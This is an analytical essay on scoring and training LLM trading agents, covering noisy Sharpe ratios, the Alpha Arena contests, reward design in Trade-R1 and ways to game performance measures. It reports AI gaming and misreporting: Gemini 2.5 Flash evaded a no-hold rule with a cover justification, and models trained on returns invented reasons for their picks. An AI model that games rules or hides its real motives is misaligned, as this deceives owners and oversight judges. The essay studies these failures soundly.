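A model makes thousands of decisions in 17 days, so its habits probably show up long before its skill does. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found the same contrast in 91 runs of six models. None had a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left over after accounting for exposure to the market and to common investment styles. Those exposures accounted for a median of 78% of the return. But a single prompt rule about holding cash cut the share of one agent's portfolio held in stocks by 30.3 percentage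 points, and the cut appeared in all six pairs of runs. A short test can therefore show whether an agent follows a rule, even when it can't show whether the rule makes money. However, Nof1 found that trivial changes to the prompt altered models' habits.

### The Sharpe ratio in the prompt

Nof1 published parts of two prompts that Claude received, one as it bought Bitcoin and one just before it sold.

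| | 19 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes since the start | 2,399 | 3,342 |
| Total return | 2.59% | 22.96% |
| Sharpe ratio shown | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| Approximate standard error | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| t-statistic | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The last two rows are not in the prompts. They depend on how often the program sampled the returns, which Nof1 does not state. Claude made 443 evaluations in the 15 hours and 44 minutes between buying and selling, or one every 2.1 minutes. If the program sampled one return per evaluation, as assumed in the table, there were about 1,130 returns by the first prompt and 1,570 by the second. With hourly returns, the t-statistics would be 0.1 and 0.2, and with returns every minute they would be 0.9 and 1.5. Under any of these assumptions, Claude could not have learned from the ratio whether it was trading well.

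Annualized under the same assumption, the two ratios are 8.9 and 12.9. Both would be exceptional for any fund, but their standard errors are 14.8 and 12.5.

The return rose almost ninefold between the prompts, but the Sharpe ratio rose by less than half. At the first prompt, Claude bought $67,000 worth of Bitcoin, about six and a half times the value of its account, and the price then rose by 2.6%. The published figures imply that the account's volatility roughly quadrupled. So the ratio discounted the gain for the extra risk, as Nof1 intended.

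In its published reasoning at the two prompts, Claude discusses prices, indicators, exit plans and available cash, but never mentions the Sharpe ratio. This is weak evidence that Claude ignored the ratio, because these are only two traces out of thousands and a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced it. Nof1 does not describe a run without the ratio in the prompt, so the ratio's effect on the trading is unknown.

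### Season 1.5 and the visible ranking

Nof1 held a second contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded synthetic tokens that track six US technology stocks and the Nasdaq index. Each model entered four parallel competitions with $10,000 in each, which made 32 accounts and $320,000 in all. Sina describes the four:

- New Baseline added no constraints.
- Monk Mode required strict stop-losses.
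- Situational Awareness showed each model its rivals' account values and ranks.
- Max Leverage lifted the limits on borrowing.

Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of their capital, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 34.59% gain in the competition with the visible ranking. Its return across all four competitions was 12.11%, so it averaged about 4.6% in the other three.

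A gap of 30 points between leveraged accounts can easily arise by chance in single runs of two weeks, over which the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 5. These results are therefore weak evidence that seeing the ranking helped Grok. Trading activity differed more clearly. Grok made 158 trades in that competition, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, up from only 43 in all of Season 1.

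Both models saw the ranking, so the ranking alone can't explain the difference between them. Sina points out that the experiment also can't show whether Grok traded sparingly because of what it saw or because of market conditions. Finding out would take repeated runs over the same dates, in which some copies of each model see the true ranking, some see a scrambled one and some see none.

Jim Moran, who tracks such contests on his blog Flat Circle, thinks most are too short and noisy to support firm conclusions, ThinkAdvisor reports. Nof1 plans a longer Season 2 with more controls, but it had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina.

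### What an agent does when it obeys a noisy score

An owner who follows a noisy score will keep switching between agents for no good reason. Suppose agent A has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, agent B has a ratio of 0, and both have an annual volatility of 10%. If their returns are independent, A has a 54% chance of being ahead after one week, 76% after a year and 92% after four years. An owner who moves all the money to the week's winner every Friday will therefore hold the better agent 54% of the time, which earns about 0.4 percentage points a year more than choosing at random. But the winner changes about 26 times a year, and each switch takes two orders. At 0.05% per order, switching costs 2.6% a year.

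Rewriting instructions has the same problem. For a stock with an annual volatility of 40%, luck typically moves the weekly ATLAS score by about 14 points in either direction, while a true Sharpe ratio of 1 adds about 2. The optimiser still has to write a diagnosis, which will mostly be explaining chance. These are calculations, but an agent has also been observed reacting to almost no evidence. The Bitcoin agent raised its holding to 55% partly because of feedback on a single day.

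Overtrading is well documented, though nobody has shown that a score caused it. In Nof1's early test runs, fees dominated the results because the agents kept taking tiny gains. Nof1 responded by requiring exit plans and encouraging fewer, larger positions. A short window does measure fees well, because they don't depend on luck, so an owner can act on them after a few days. If each trade were the size of the account and incurred a 0.05% fee, Qwen's 1,418 trades would cost 71% of the starting money and Grok's 158 would cost 8%.

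Leverage makes gains and losses larger but barely changes the Sharpe ratio, so the t-statistic hardly moves either. Although Nof1 allowed leverage partly because it "speeds up outcomes" and therefore learning, an agent learns no more about its skill from a week of trading at 20 times leverage than from a week without any.

The idea that these agents bet more after losses is so far only a prediction, but a score based on rank gives them a clear incentive to do so. Suppose an agent with no edge is 10 percentage points behind the leader with two weeks left, and the leader holds only cash. The agent's chance of catching up is 15% if its annual volatility is 50%, and 31% if its volatility is 100%. A contest that counts only rank does not penalize it for losing by more. Season 1 was a poor test of the prediction because the models saw no ranking and could not add to an open position, which ruled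 out the common mistake of buying more as the price falls. The models did see a ranking in Season 1.5, but the published results do not compare the size of their bets when ahead and when behind.

A short window can also hide benefits that arrive later. Suppose an agent buys crash insurance that costs 0.2% of the account a week and pays 30% in a crash that comes about once in two years. The insurance gains about 9% on average over two years, but it loses money in 103 weeks out of 104, so an agent guided by a weekly score will soon cancel it. No experiment described here has tested for this effect, but in Trading-R1 it follows from the design, because the training labels exclude anything that happens after 15 days.

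### Short windows and changing markets

The best argument for a short window is that markets change. A four-year record may describe a strategy that stopped working two years ago. In *AlphaCrafter* (2026), older machine-learning methods, notably the LSTM, a type of neural network, did well in backtests and much worse in live trading with simulated money. The paper attributes the decline to overfitting and market shifts. Only the market shifts favour a shorter window, since an overfitted model generally needs more data.

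A short window can be enough to identify some good strategies. Nof1 argues that when decisions are minutes or hours apart, good reasoning tends to show in the results soon. That would hold for an agent that makes many small, independent bets with a reliable edge. An agent with a true annual ratio of 10 needs only 15 days to reach an expected t of 2, but nothing in the Alpha Arena results suggests that an LLM agent is close to that ratio.

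A simple calculation shows how noise and staleness trade off. Suppose that an owner estimates the agent's current annual Sharpe ratio from the last T years of returns. The true ratio drifts at random, and its change over a year has a standard deviation of s. The estimate's noise has a variance of about 1/T. Because the window averages over older values of the ratio, it adds a staleness error with a variance of s²T/3. The total squared error is

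1/T + s²T/3

which is smallest when T = √3/s. The table gives the typical size of each error, in units of the annual Sharpe ratio.

| Window | Noise | Staleness, s = 1 | Total error, s = 1 | Total error, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.2 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 17 days | 4.6 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
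| 10 years | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 5.5 |

A drift of s = 1 is fast enough to turn a good agent into a useless one within a year, yet the best window is still about 21 months. For s = 3 it is seven months, and a one-week window would be best only if s were about 90. A sudden break, such as a change in a market's rules, can make an old record worthless overnight. The owner should then discard that record, but the new one will be mostly noise for a long time.

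An owner who can't wait can react less strongly instead. Suppose the true annual ratios of similar agents are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1. After T years, the best estimate of an agent's true ratio, ignoring drift, is its observed ratio multiplied by T/(T + 1). For one week, that multiplier is 1/53, which reduces the $10,000 agent's ratio from 3.5 to 0.07. The multiplier rises to 50% after one year and 80% after four.

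## When the reward and the goal come apart

A longer record makes a score less noisy, but it doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict from daily prices, trading volumes and technical indicators whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. The model learned first from labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning with GRPO, where a program marked each answer 1 or 0 for correctness and format. After training, it predicted better than the original model but earned less in a simulated market. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Forecasting* that the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

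### Being right and making money

Suppose Bitcoin moves by 0.5% on 16 days out of 20 and by 5% on the other four. Two agents bet on the direction every day, gaining the size of the move if they are right and losing it if they are wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on quiet days | 13 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Right on wild days | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Reward (correct answers) | 14 | 11 |
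| Profit on quiet days | +5% | 0% |
| Profit on wild days | −10% | +10% |
| Total profit | −5% | +10% |

Training on this reward would favour agent A, which is right 70% of the time and loses money. Its average gain is 0.82% and its average loss is 2.75%, so it would have to be right 77% of the time to break even. The reward does not depend on the size of the move, and there are four times as many quiet days to learn from. The third category in Jang and colleagues' experiment makes this worse, because a model gets a full point for correctly predicting a day with almost nothing to gain.

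Singhi also warns that accuracy and profit are only weakly linked for Bitcoin, whose returns are lopsided and include many extreme moves. Jang and colleagues call their result a case of objective mismatch and reward hacking. That is probably right, although Bitcoin is volatile enough that luck could explain part of the gap. Comparing the two models on the days with the largest moves would test this more directly.

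Training a model to predict correctly can also lead to profitable trades, at least in simulation. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outcomes of prediction-market questions. It matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in accuracy, and its simulated bets on Polymarket returned an estimated 10% or more. Prediction is a closer proxy for profit in such a market because each contract pays one dollar or nothing, so the probability of a payout is most of what a bettor needs to know. For example, someone who pays 40 cents for a contract with a 50% chance of paying out can expect to make 25%.

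Returns also depend on how bets are chosen and sized. Wang and colleagues took 58 forecasts that their agent had made on Polymarket and applied different betting rules to them. A flat stake of $10 lost 10.7%. Staking in proportion to the agent's claimed edge, the gap between its probability and the market's, lost 55.5%. Their own system, which filtered the bets and sized them at a quarter of the Kelly stake, made 15.9%, but on only 42 bets. The forecasts were poor. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that answering "50%" every time would have scored. With forecasts like these, a large disagreement with the market is more likely to be the agent's mistake than a good bet, so the proportional rule put the most money on the worst forecasts.

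### Features tuned to a correlation

In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) used a proxy to tune only one part of a trading system. A Qwen3 language model read each day's news and company filings and produced numerical scores for each stock, such as sentiment and importance. A separate reinforcement-learning agent combined these scores with prices to trade 20 large US stocks and an index fund.

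Claude proposed changes to the Qwen model's prompt, and Yang judged each version mainly by the information coefficient, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual returns of different stocks over the next five days. The best of six prompts raised the average daily coefficient, divided by its standard deviation, from −0.024 to +0.104 in January 2025. In February, the same prompt scored −0.044, and the share of its up-or-down predictions that were correct fell from 71% to 25%, so much of the January improvement was probably luck.

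Yang then trained the agent on data from 2023 and 2024 and tested it on the two halves of 2025. A shock over US tariffs hit markets in the first half, while the second was calmer.

| Inputs | Sharpe ratio, first half | Sharpe ratio, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Prices and LLM features | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Prices and economic indicators | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| All three | −0.27 | 1.04 |

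The LLM features seem to have hurt performance during the shock and helped afterwards. But each figure averages only five training runs, and none of the first-half differences from the price-only agent is statistically significant. Yang puts the chance of detecting a Sharpe ratio difference of 0.3 at less than half. The first half also included January, the month used to tune the prompt, which should if anything have favoured the LLM features.

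Yang's explanation is plausible even so. The information coefficient measures whether an agent can tell which stocks will do better than others, but when a shock drives them all down together, the decision whether to hold stocks at all matters more. A market-wide number such as the VIX, which tracks expected volatility, is the same for every stock on a given day, so it can't rank them or contribute to the information coefficient. Yet the economic indicators, which include the VIX, were associated with the highest Sharpe ratio in the second half, and anyone choosing inputs by the information coefficient alone would have excluded them.

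### Training on profit alone

One solution is to reward the agent for profit, though the reward would then depend partly on market luck and not on whether the agent had a good reason for its trade. Under this reward, agent B would score +10 and agent A −5.

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Each day, the model received a long digest of news, market data and interviews about Chinese shares, and one of 15 investment styles, such as seeking reliable dividends or companies recovering from trouble. It then wrote an argument and picked stocks. Its reward was the return on those stocks over the next ten days, minus the return on China's CSI 300 index and trading costs of 0.3%. Training used data from July 2024 to June 2025, and the test ran from July to October 2025. Sun and colleagues also tested the model on US shares,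 which it had not seen in training.

Two versions in the table add a check on reasoning, in which another language model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1.

| Model | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |
| Untrained | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Trained on returns alone | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
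| Returns plus fixed reasoning bonus | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Returns scaled by reasoning | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

Training on returns alone added five percentage points to the return on Chinese shares, but it halved the reasoning score and raised the hallucination rate from 2% to 23%. On US shares, the model earned about four points less than it would have without any training.

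Sun and colleagues think the model memorised which Chinese stocks had been rising and invented reasons for picking them. GRPO would reinforce an invented justification along with the winning pick it supports. A memorised list of Chinese winners would still work in the months just after training, but it would be useless for US shares. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Researchers could test it by hiding the companies' names and checking whether the advantage on Chinese shares disappears.

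*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a similar conjecture about why language models take shortcuts on science questions. If training rewards only the final answer, guessing and then checking is always better than giving up, and a derived answer earns no more than a guessed one. The paper suggests penalising bad processes as well as wrong answers during training, but it has not tested whether training causes the shortcuts.

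### Adding a judge of the reasoning

Trade-R1's remedy is to have a second language model, Doubao-seed-1.8, judge each answer. The full digest runs to about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is long enough for a judge to miss things. A program therefore finds the passages that mention the chosen stocks and keeps the most relevant, which cuts the judge's reading to about 10,000 tokens. The judge then gives three scores:

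- how well the evidence supports the reasoning
- how well the decision follows from the reasoning
- how well the decision fits the evidence

The reasoning score, s, is their average. The third comparison matters because a model could reason well from the facts it quotes while leaving out the ones that count against its pick.

The simpler way to use s is to add it to the market reward r, as in r + 2s. A model can then make up for a bad pick with a tidy argument. *Janus-Q* (2026) criticises additive trading rewards because one term can offset another. A related problem arose in Trading-R1's abandoned first version, where the model padded its theses to collect points for structure.

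Multiplying the return r by the reasoning score s avoids the offset but creates a new loophole. If a trade loses 4%, sound reasoning (s = 1) gets a reward of −4 and nonsense (s = 0) gets 0, so the model can shrink its penalty by reasoning badly. When Sun and colleagues tried this version, the model's reasoning score averaged 0.711 on winning trades and 0.578 on losing ones. The model writes its argument before the outcome is known, but it may learn which kinds of trade usually lose and reason worse on those. The gap could also arise because badly supported picks lose more often.

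The asymmetric formula closes the loophole:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive

reward = r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

| Reasoning score | Plain product, 4% gain | Plain product, 4% loss | Asymmetric, 4% gain | Asymmetric, 4% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −8 |
| 0.5 | +2 | −2 | +4 | −6 |
| 1 | +4 | −4 | +6 | −4 |

Better reasoning now raises the reward whether the trade wins or loses. Under this formula, the model's reasoning score on losing trades was 0.966.

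However, when s is above 0.75, gains count for more than losses of the same size, a side effect of the formula that Sun and colleagues do not discuss. A well-argued bet with an even chance of gaining or losing 4% has an expected profit of zero but an expected reward of +1, and doubling the swing doubles that reward. The formula therefore encourages a model that reasons well to pick volatile stocks. The model trained with it did have the deepest drawdown on Chinese shares, at 12.0% against 9.8% for the untrained model. This is weak evidence, because the version with the fixed bonus had almost the same drawdown without this bias.

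### How well the remedy worked

On Chinese shares, the asymmetric formula more than doubled the reasoning score compared with training on returns alone, without reducing profit. Sun and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their claim that it also generalises better to other markets. On US shares, the model trained with the formula returned 15.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points between runs, while the untrained model returned 16.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The formula's return was 2.7 points higher than that of training on returns alone, so it recovered some of what training had lost. Even this is uncertain, because with five runs each, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points.

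The improvement in reasoning also didn't carry over to US shares. The remedied model's reasoning score there was almost the same as the untrained model's, and its hallucination rate was slightly higher, at 8.0% against 6.9%. On Chinese shares, the version with the fixed bonus reasoned far better than the returns-only model, but it had the lowest US return of all. Checking the reasoning evidently didn't stop a model from learning things that worked only in China.

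The runs used different random seeds but all covered the same four months. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from four months has a standard error of about 1.7, which is larger than the gap between any two models in the test. No version of Qwen3-8B, trained or not, had a higher Sharpe ratio than the local index in either market. In China, for example, the index's ratio was 3.3 and the remedied model's was 3.0. Wang also treats a few good months as weak evidence of skill, since even a year of a single run was not enough to distinguish most of the models in that benchmark.

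The judge is itself a proxy, since it checks whether an argument fits the news, which the market may already have priced in. DeepSeek-R1, which took the same test without extra training, earned more than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both markets despite much lower reasoning scores. Sun and colleagues also used the score both to train the model and to report its improvement, so part of the rise may come from the model learning what this particular judge scores highly. They stopped training at a preset point and acknowledge that a longer run might have taught the model to exploit the judge.

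They also argue that the formula filters out luck, because a lucky trade with poor reasoning earns only half its usual reward. But multiplying a return scales the skill and the luck in it equally, so the formula helps only if the judge scores skilled picks higher than lucky ones. On Chinese shares, the remedied model's answers received an average score of 0.97 with little variation, so by then the judge hardly distinguished one answer from another.

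### When extra rewards are safe

Reward shaping means adding extra terms to a reward, such as the fixed bonus for reasoning, to speed up or direct learning. Shaping is useful when the real reward comes too late or too rarely for the agent to learn from, but it can easily change what the agent learns to do.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned the reward on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

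Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s (everything relevant about the agent's situation) a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

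The reason is that the bonuses cancel out. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change. If γ is 1, this holds only if the process ends and the final state has a potential of zero. With this kind of bonus, an agent riding a bicycle in circles would lose on the second half of each circle whatever it had gained on the first.

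Since every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this bonus has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is. The bonus is therefore a hint that the agent can correct with experience.

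Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a bonus may not do so in every case.

Suppose that a trading agent's potential Φ is minus the current drawdown in percent, and that γ = 1. The agent loses 5 points when the account falls 5% below its peak and regains them when the account recovers. If trading stops while the account is still down, the agent regains the points at that moment, because the final potential is zero. The bonus warns the agent early that a trade is going wrong, but it can't make the best policy more cautious. An owner who would give up some profit for smaller drawdowns has a different goal, which the main reward has to include.

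Li (2026), in *Towards Smarter Trading*, trains a trading model on a reward with five parts. One part favours purchases worth between 5% and 15% of the account and penalises "dust trades", which include any purchase worth less than 2%. This bonus depends on the size of the order and is never subtracted later, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If a stock's prospects justify putting only 1% of the account into it, the model may still earn more reward by buying 5%. Li describes the purpose as trading discipline, which is reasonable, but the reward no longer measures profit alone.

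### A point for every profitable trade

Suppose a trading agent receives a bonus of one point for each trade it closes at a profit. It starts the month with ten equal positions, each in a different stock. Each stock rises or falls by 1% of its starting price every day, with equal probability, for 20 trading days. The agent decides when to sell each position and keeps the proceeds in cash. Every selling rule has an expected profit of zero, but some earn the agent many more points than others.

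| Rule | Points, out of 10 | Average gain on those | Average result on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at the first 1% gain and never sell at a loss | 8.2 | +1.0% | −4.7% |
| Sell after the first day | 5.0 | +1.0% | −1.0% |
| Sell at the first 1% loss and otherwise hold to the end | 1.6 | +5.1% | −1.0% |

The first rule earns five times as many points as the third by selling after small gains and holding positions with large losses. No rule can earn more in this example, because selling at a loss gives up the chance of a point and waiting after a gain puts the point at risk. People tend to trade like this even without a bonus, which economists call the disposition effect.

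Now suppose the stocks tend to keep moving in the same direction, so the third rule makes money. If a point is worth as much to the agent as a 1% gain on one position, the agent would prefer the third rule only if it earned over about 0.7% more per position than the first. It would give up any smaller advantage to collect points.

If the agent can reinvest, it can collect even more points by selling every position after one day, whatever the result, and immediately buying again. This earns half a point per position per day, or about 100 points in the month instead of 8.2, but it makes no money before costs and loses money after them.

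A potential-based version would use the number of open positions in profit as Φ. The agent would gain a point when a position moved into profit and lose it when the position fell back or closed. The points would always add up to zero, so no selling rule could earn more points than another.

### Getting round a rule

An agent can also satisfy the wording of a rule but not its purpose, without being trained to. While testing the software for Alpha Arena, Nof1 tried a version that barred a model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model could also set a trading plan with a one-line thought. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the limit, its internal reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then set a trading plan, with a neutral line to justify the change, and went back to holding.

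Nof1 calls this rule-gaming, because the model followed the rule's wording but not its intent. No learning algorithm was adjusting the model, so this was not reward hacking in the strict sense. Holding may also have been the right decision. At Alpha Arena's pace, the limit would have forced some other action roughly every ten minutes, and the agents in Nof1's early runs were already trading too much.

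It is more worrying that the model gave its real motive in its internal reasoning but not in the line it wrote for others to see. A judge like Trade-R1's can assess only the text it receives. If that text is a justification written for the reader, a high score shows that the justification is consistent with the evidence, but not that it was the real reason for the trade.

### When the agent never tries anything else

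A reward can also fail because the agent never tries the behaviour that would serve the goal. One developer used reinforcement learning to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write machine-learning code for trading cryptocurrency. A program ran the code on real market data, and the resulting Sharpe ratio was the reward. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), of which GRPO is a variant.

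The developer reviewed what the model had written during 775 overnight experiments. It had used LightGBM, a decision-tree library, 96% of the time, and no other method had a measurable share. It had tried to construct new inputs from the data in only one experiment. About 43% of the programs had failed to run, most often because they referred to columns that did not exist.

The prompt contained a complete working example that used LightGBM, and the developer concluded that the model had learned to copy it. Copying was a safe way to get a score when so many programs crashed. Reinforcement learning can only make an answer more likely after the model has produced it, so rewarding the model based on the Sharpe ratio could provide very little information about methods it never tried.

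The developer then reset the model, removed the example, and listed the available packages and data columns instead. It is unclear how much the reward contributed to the problem, because an untrained Mistral-7B might have copied the example just as often.

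## Scores raised by hiding rare losses

If the score values every open position at its market price each day, an agent can't raise it by keeping losing trades open. But a trader without skill can still earn an excellent score by taking risks that lead to losses so rarely that few feedback windows contain one.

A strategy that gains 1% a month with probability 0.99 and loses 99% with probability 0.01 has an expected return of zero (0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 99%), and anyone who keeps using it will almost certainly lose nearly all their money eventually. Yet 89% of twelve-month windows contain no such loss (0.99¹² = 0.886). If ordinary price movements add noise with a standard deviation of 1% a month, the strategy's Sharpe ratio in those windows is about 1 on monthly returns, or 3.5 annualized.

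The tests for luck described earlier make the strategy look even better. After a quiet year its t-statistic is 3.5, and Bailey and López de Prado's minimum track record length is only about five months. Their correction for skewness and kurtosis doesn't help, because without the crash the returns follow a bell curve.

### Selling insurance

The usual way to get such a record is to sell insurance against market falls. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, until a certain date. The seller collects a premium and pays out if the market price falls below the strike. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) described a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that sold puts on the S&P 500 every month, with strikes about 7% below the index and at most three months until expiry. He calculated its results from actual market prices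 between January 1992 and December 1999.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund had $10 million when it made its first trade on 20 December 1991, selling 2,300 puts with a strike of 360 while the index stood at 387. By 17 January the index had risen to 419, the puts had lost most of their value, and the fund had gained $805,000. But each put covered 100 units of the index, so the fund was insuring about $83 million of shares. The S&P 500 had fallen 20% in one day on 19 October 1987, and a repeat would have cost the fund at least $10.9 million, more than it had.

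No such day came during the eight years. The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, and another 16.2% in September, but October and November were its two best months and it ended the year up 87.3%. Its annual results showed no losing year.

An agent can do the same without trading options. Lo's second imaginary fund only bought and sold shares. In one stock it held 5,850 shares at a price of $40.25, and when the price fell to $36.50 the following week, it raised its holding to 33,013. The trades followed a formula that reproduces the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put, though they look like ordinary bargain-hunting. Lo asks the reader to imagine a portfolio of 500 such stocks, where the pattern would be very hard to spot in a list of positions.

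### Doubling up and smoothing

Gamblers have long known a cruder version. Suppose an agent bets 1% of its account on a coin toss, doubles the stake after each loss and stops at its first win. It can afford six tosses, because the stakes add up to 63% of the account (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) and a seventh would require another 64%. The agent gains 1% with probability 63/64 and loses 63% with probability 1/64. As before, the expected return is zero, but the usual result is a gain of 1%.

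A trader can also hide losses that have already happened. Managers of funds that hold rarely traded assets have to estimate what those assets are worth. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes how they can spread a loss over several months of estimates, which leaves the average return unchanged but lowers the standard deviation of returns. A fund with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would show about 1.7 if each month it reported the average of its last three monthly returns. An agent that trades large listed stocks can't do this, because the exchange supplies the prices, but one that holds thinly traded tokens might be able to if its score depends on its own valuations.

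### The best way to game a Sharpe ratio

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the strategy that gives a manager with no skill the highest Sharpe ratio. The manager sells puts and calls (options that pay out when the price rises), giving up the largest gains and accepting occasional very large losses. In one example, a stock index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.63, and adding the best pair of options raises it to 0.74. No combination of options can raise it above 0.75.

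The improvement is modest because it accounts for all possible outcomes, including the crashes. A record that happens to miss the crashes can look far better. In a quiet year, the 1% strategy shows a Sharpe ratio of 3.5. For comparison, Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knew which half of the companies in each industry would do better over the coming year. With data from 1981 to 1999, this analyst's Sharpe ratio was 4.26 across all industries and not much above 3 in about half of the individual industries.

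They also worked out that, to maximise the Sharpe ratio over a whole scoring period, a manager should borrow more after a poor start and take less risk after a lucky one. Suppose the best available strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and the manager's returns so far have had a volatility of 15%. By their formula, a manager who has averaged 2% above the risk-free rate should aim to average 30% above it from now on, while one who has averaged 14% above it should aim for only 8%. An agent that sees its own Sharpe ratio and tries to maximise it would therefore have a reason to raise its leverage after bad results, even if it had no rivals to catch up with.

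### A measure that resists manipulation

In 2007, Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch published a manipulation-proof performance measure (MPPM). In the form that Rácz gives, it is

Θ = 1 / [(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{ (1/T) × Σₜ [(1 + rₜ) / (1 + fₜ)]^(1−ρ) }

where rₜ is the return in period t, fₜ is the risk-free rate, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. The number ρ sets how heavily the measure penalises risk, and is usually between 2 and 4. The result is an annual rate. A perfectly safe investment that beat the risk-free rate by Θ, continuously compounded, would get the same score.

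Higher returns always raise Θ, but each extra point of gain adds less than the one before, and each extra point of loss subtracts more. Leverage alone therefore can't keep raising the score. Each period's term also doesn't depend on earlier results, so a manager gains nothing by changing the amount of risk after a good or bad start.

With ρ = 3 and a risk-free rate of zero, a month in which the 1% strategy gains 1% adds 1.01⁻² = 0.98 to the sum, while a month in which it loses 99% adds 0.01⁻² = 10,000.

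| Twelve-month record | Share of windows | Annual Sharpe ratio | MPPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 89% | 3.5 | +11.8% |
| One crash | 11% | −0.9 | −4,036% |

The MPPM shows the severity of the crash much better than the Sharpe ratio does. An MPPM of −4,036% means that practically nothing is left, whereas a Sharpe ratio of −0.9 can also come from an ordinary bad year. In a quiet year, however, the MPPM gives this worthless strategy the same score as a safe investment that pays 11.8% more than government debt.

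The measure is still manipulation-proof in the sense its inventors intended, because a manager without information can't raise the *expected* score by departing from the benchmark. Averaged over all windows, the strategy's MPPM is about −450%. But a program that adjusts an agent works from only one window at a time, and it would reward the agent in 89% of them, because no formula that uses only past returns can penalise a loss that hasn't happened yet.

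Such a formula can sometimes flag a record that looks too smooth. Rácz describes the doubt ratio, proposed by Brown and colleagues in 2010, which is roughly 2 × (average excess return) / variance + 1. A high value suggests an implausible fear of risk. Of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had ratios above 150, and 27 of those also looked suspicious on other statistical tests. The 1% strategy has a doubt ratio of about 200 in a quiet year, so this test would flag it, but the ratio would fall to about 50 if the noise were 2% a month. For Capital Decimation Partners, the ratio is only about 20.

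### Why rewards for skill also reward mimics

When a score can't be used to distinguish skill from hidden risk, it is also hard to design payment terms that do. Foster and Young (2007) showed why in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proving that a manager with no skill can copy any series of excess returns, without knowing how a skilled manager produces them, until a crash wipes out the fund.

Suppose the mimic has $10,000 and wants to make 1% this month. He sells 10,100 options, each of which pays $1 if some unlikely event occurs. At a fair price of 0.99 cents each, they bring in $100. He now has $10,100, just enough to pay every buyer. He makes 1% if the event doesn't occur and loses everything if it does. His chance of surviving the month is at least 1/1.01, or 99%, so this trade is almost exactly the 1% strategy. In general, the chance of surviving is at least one divided by the compound excess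 return he is copying.

Hedge funds commonly charge 2% of assets and 20% of profits. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund whose skilled manager beats a risk-free rate of 5% by 10% every year. That manager would earn over $80 million in fees in ten years. A mimic has only a 39% chance of lasting ten years, but his expected fees are over $40 million.

They then tested the usual remedies:

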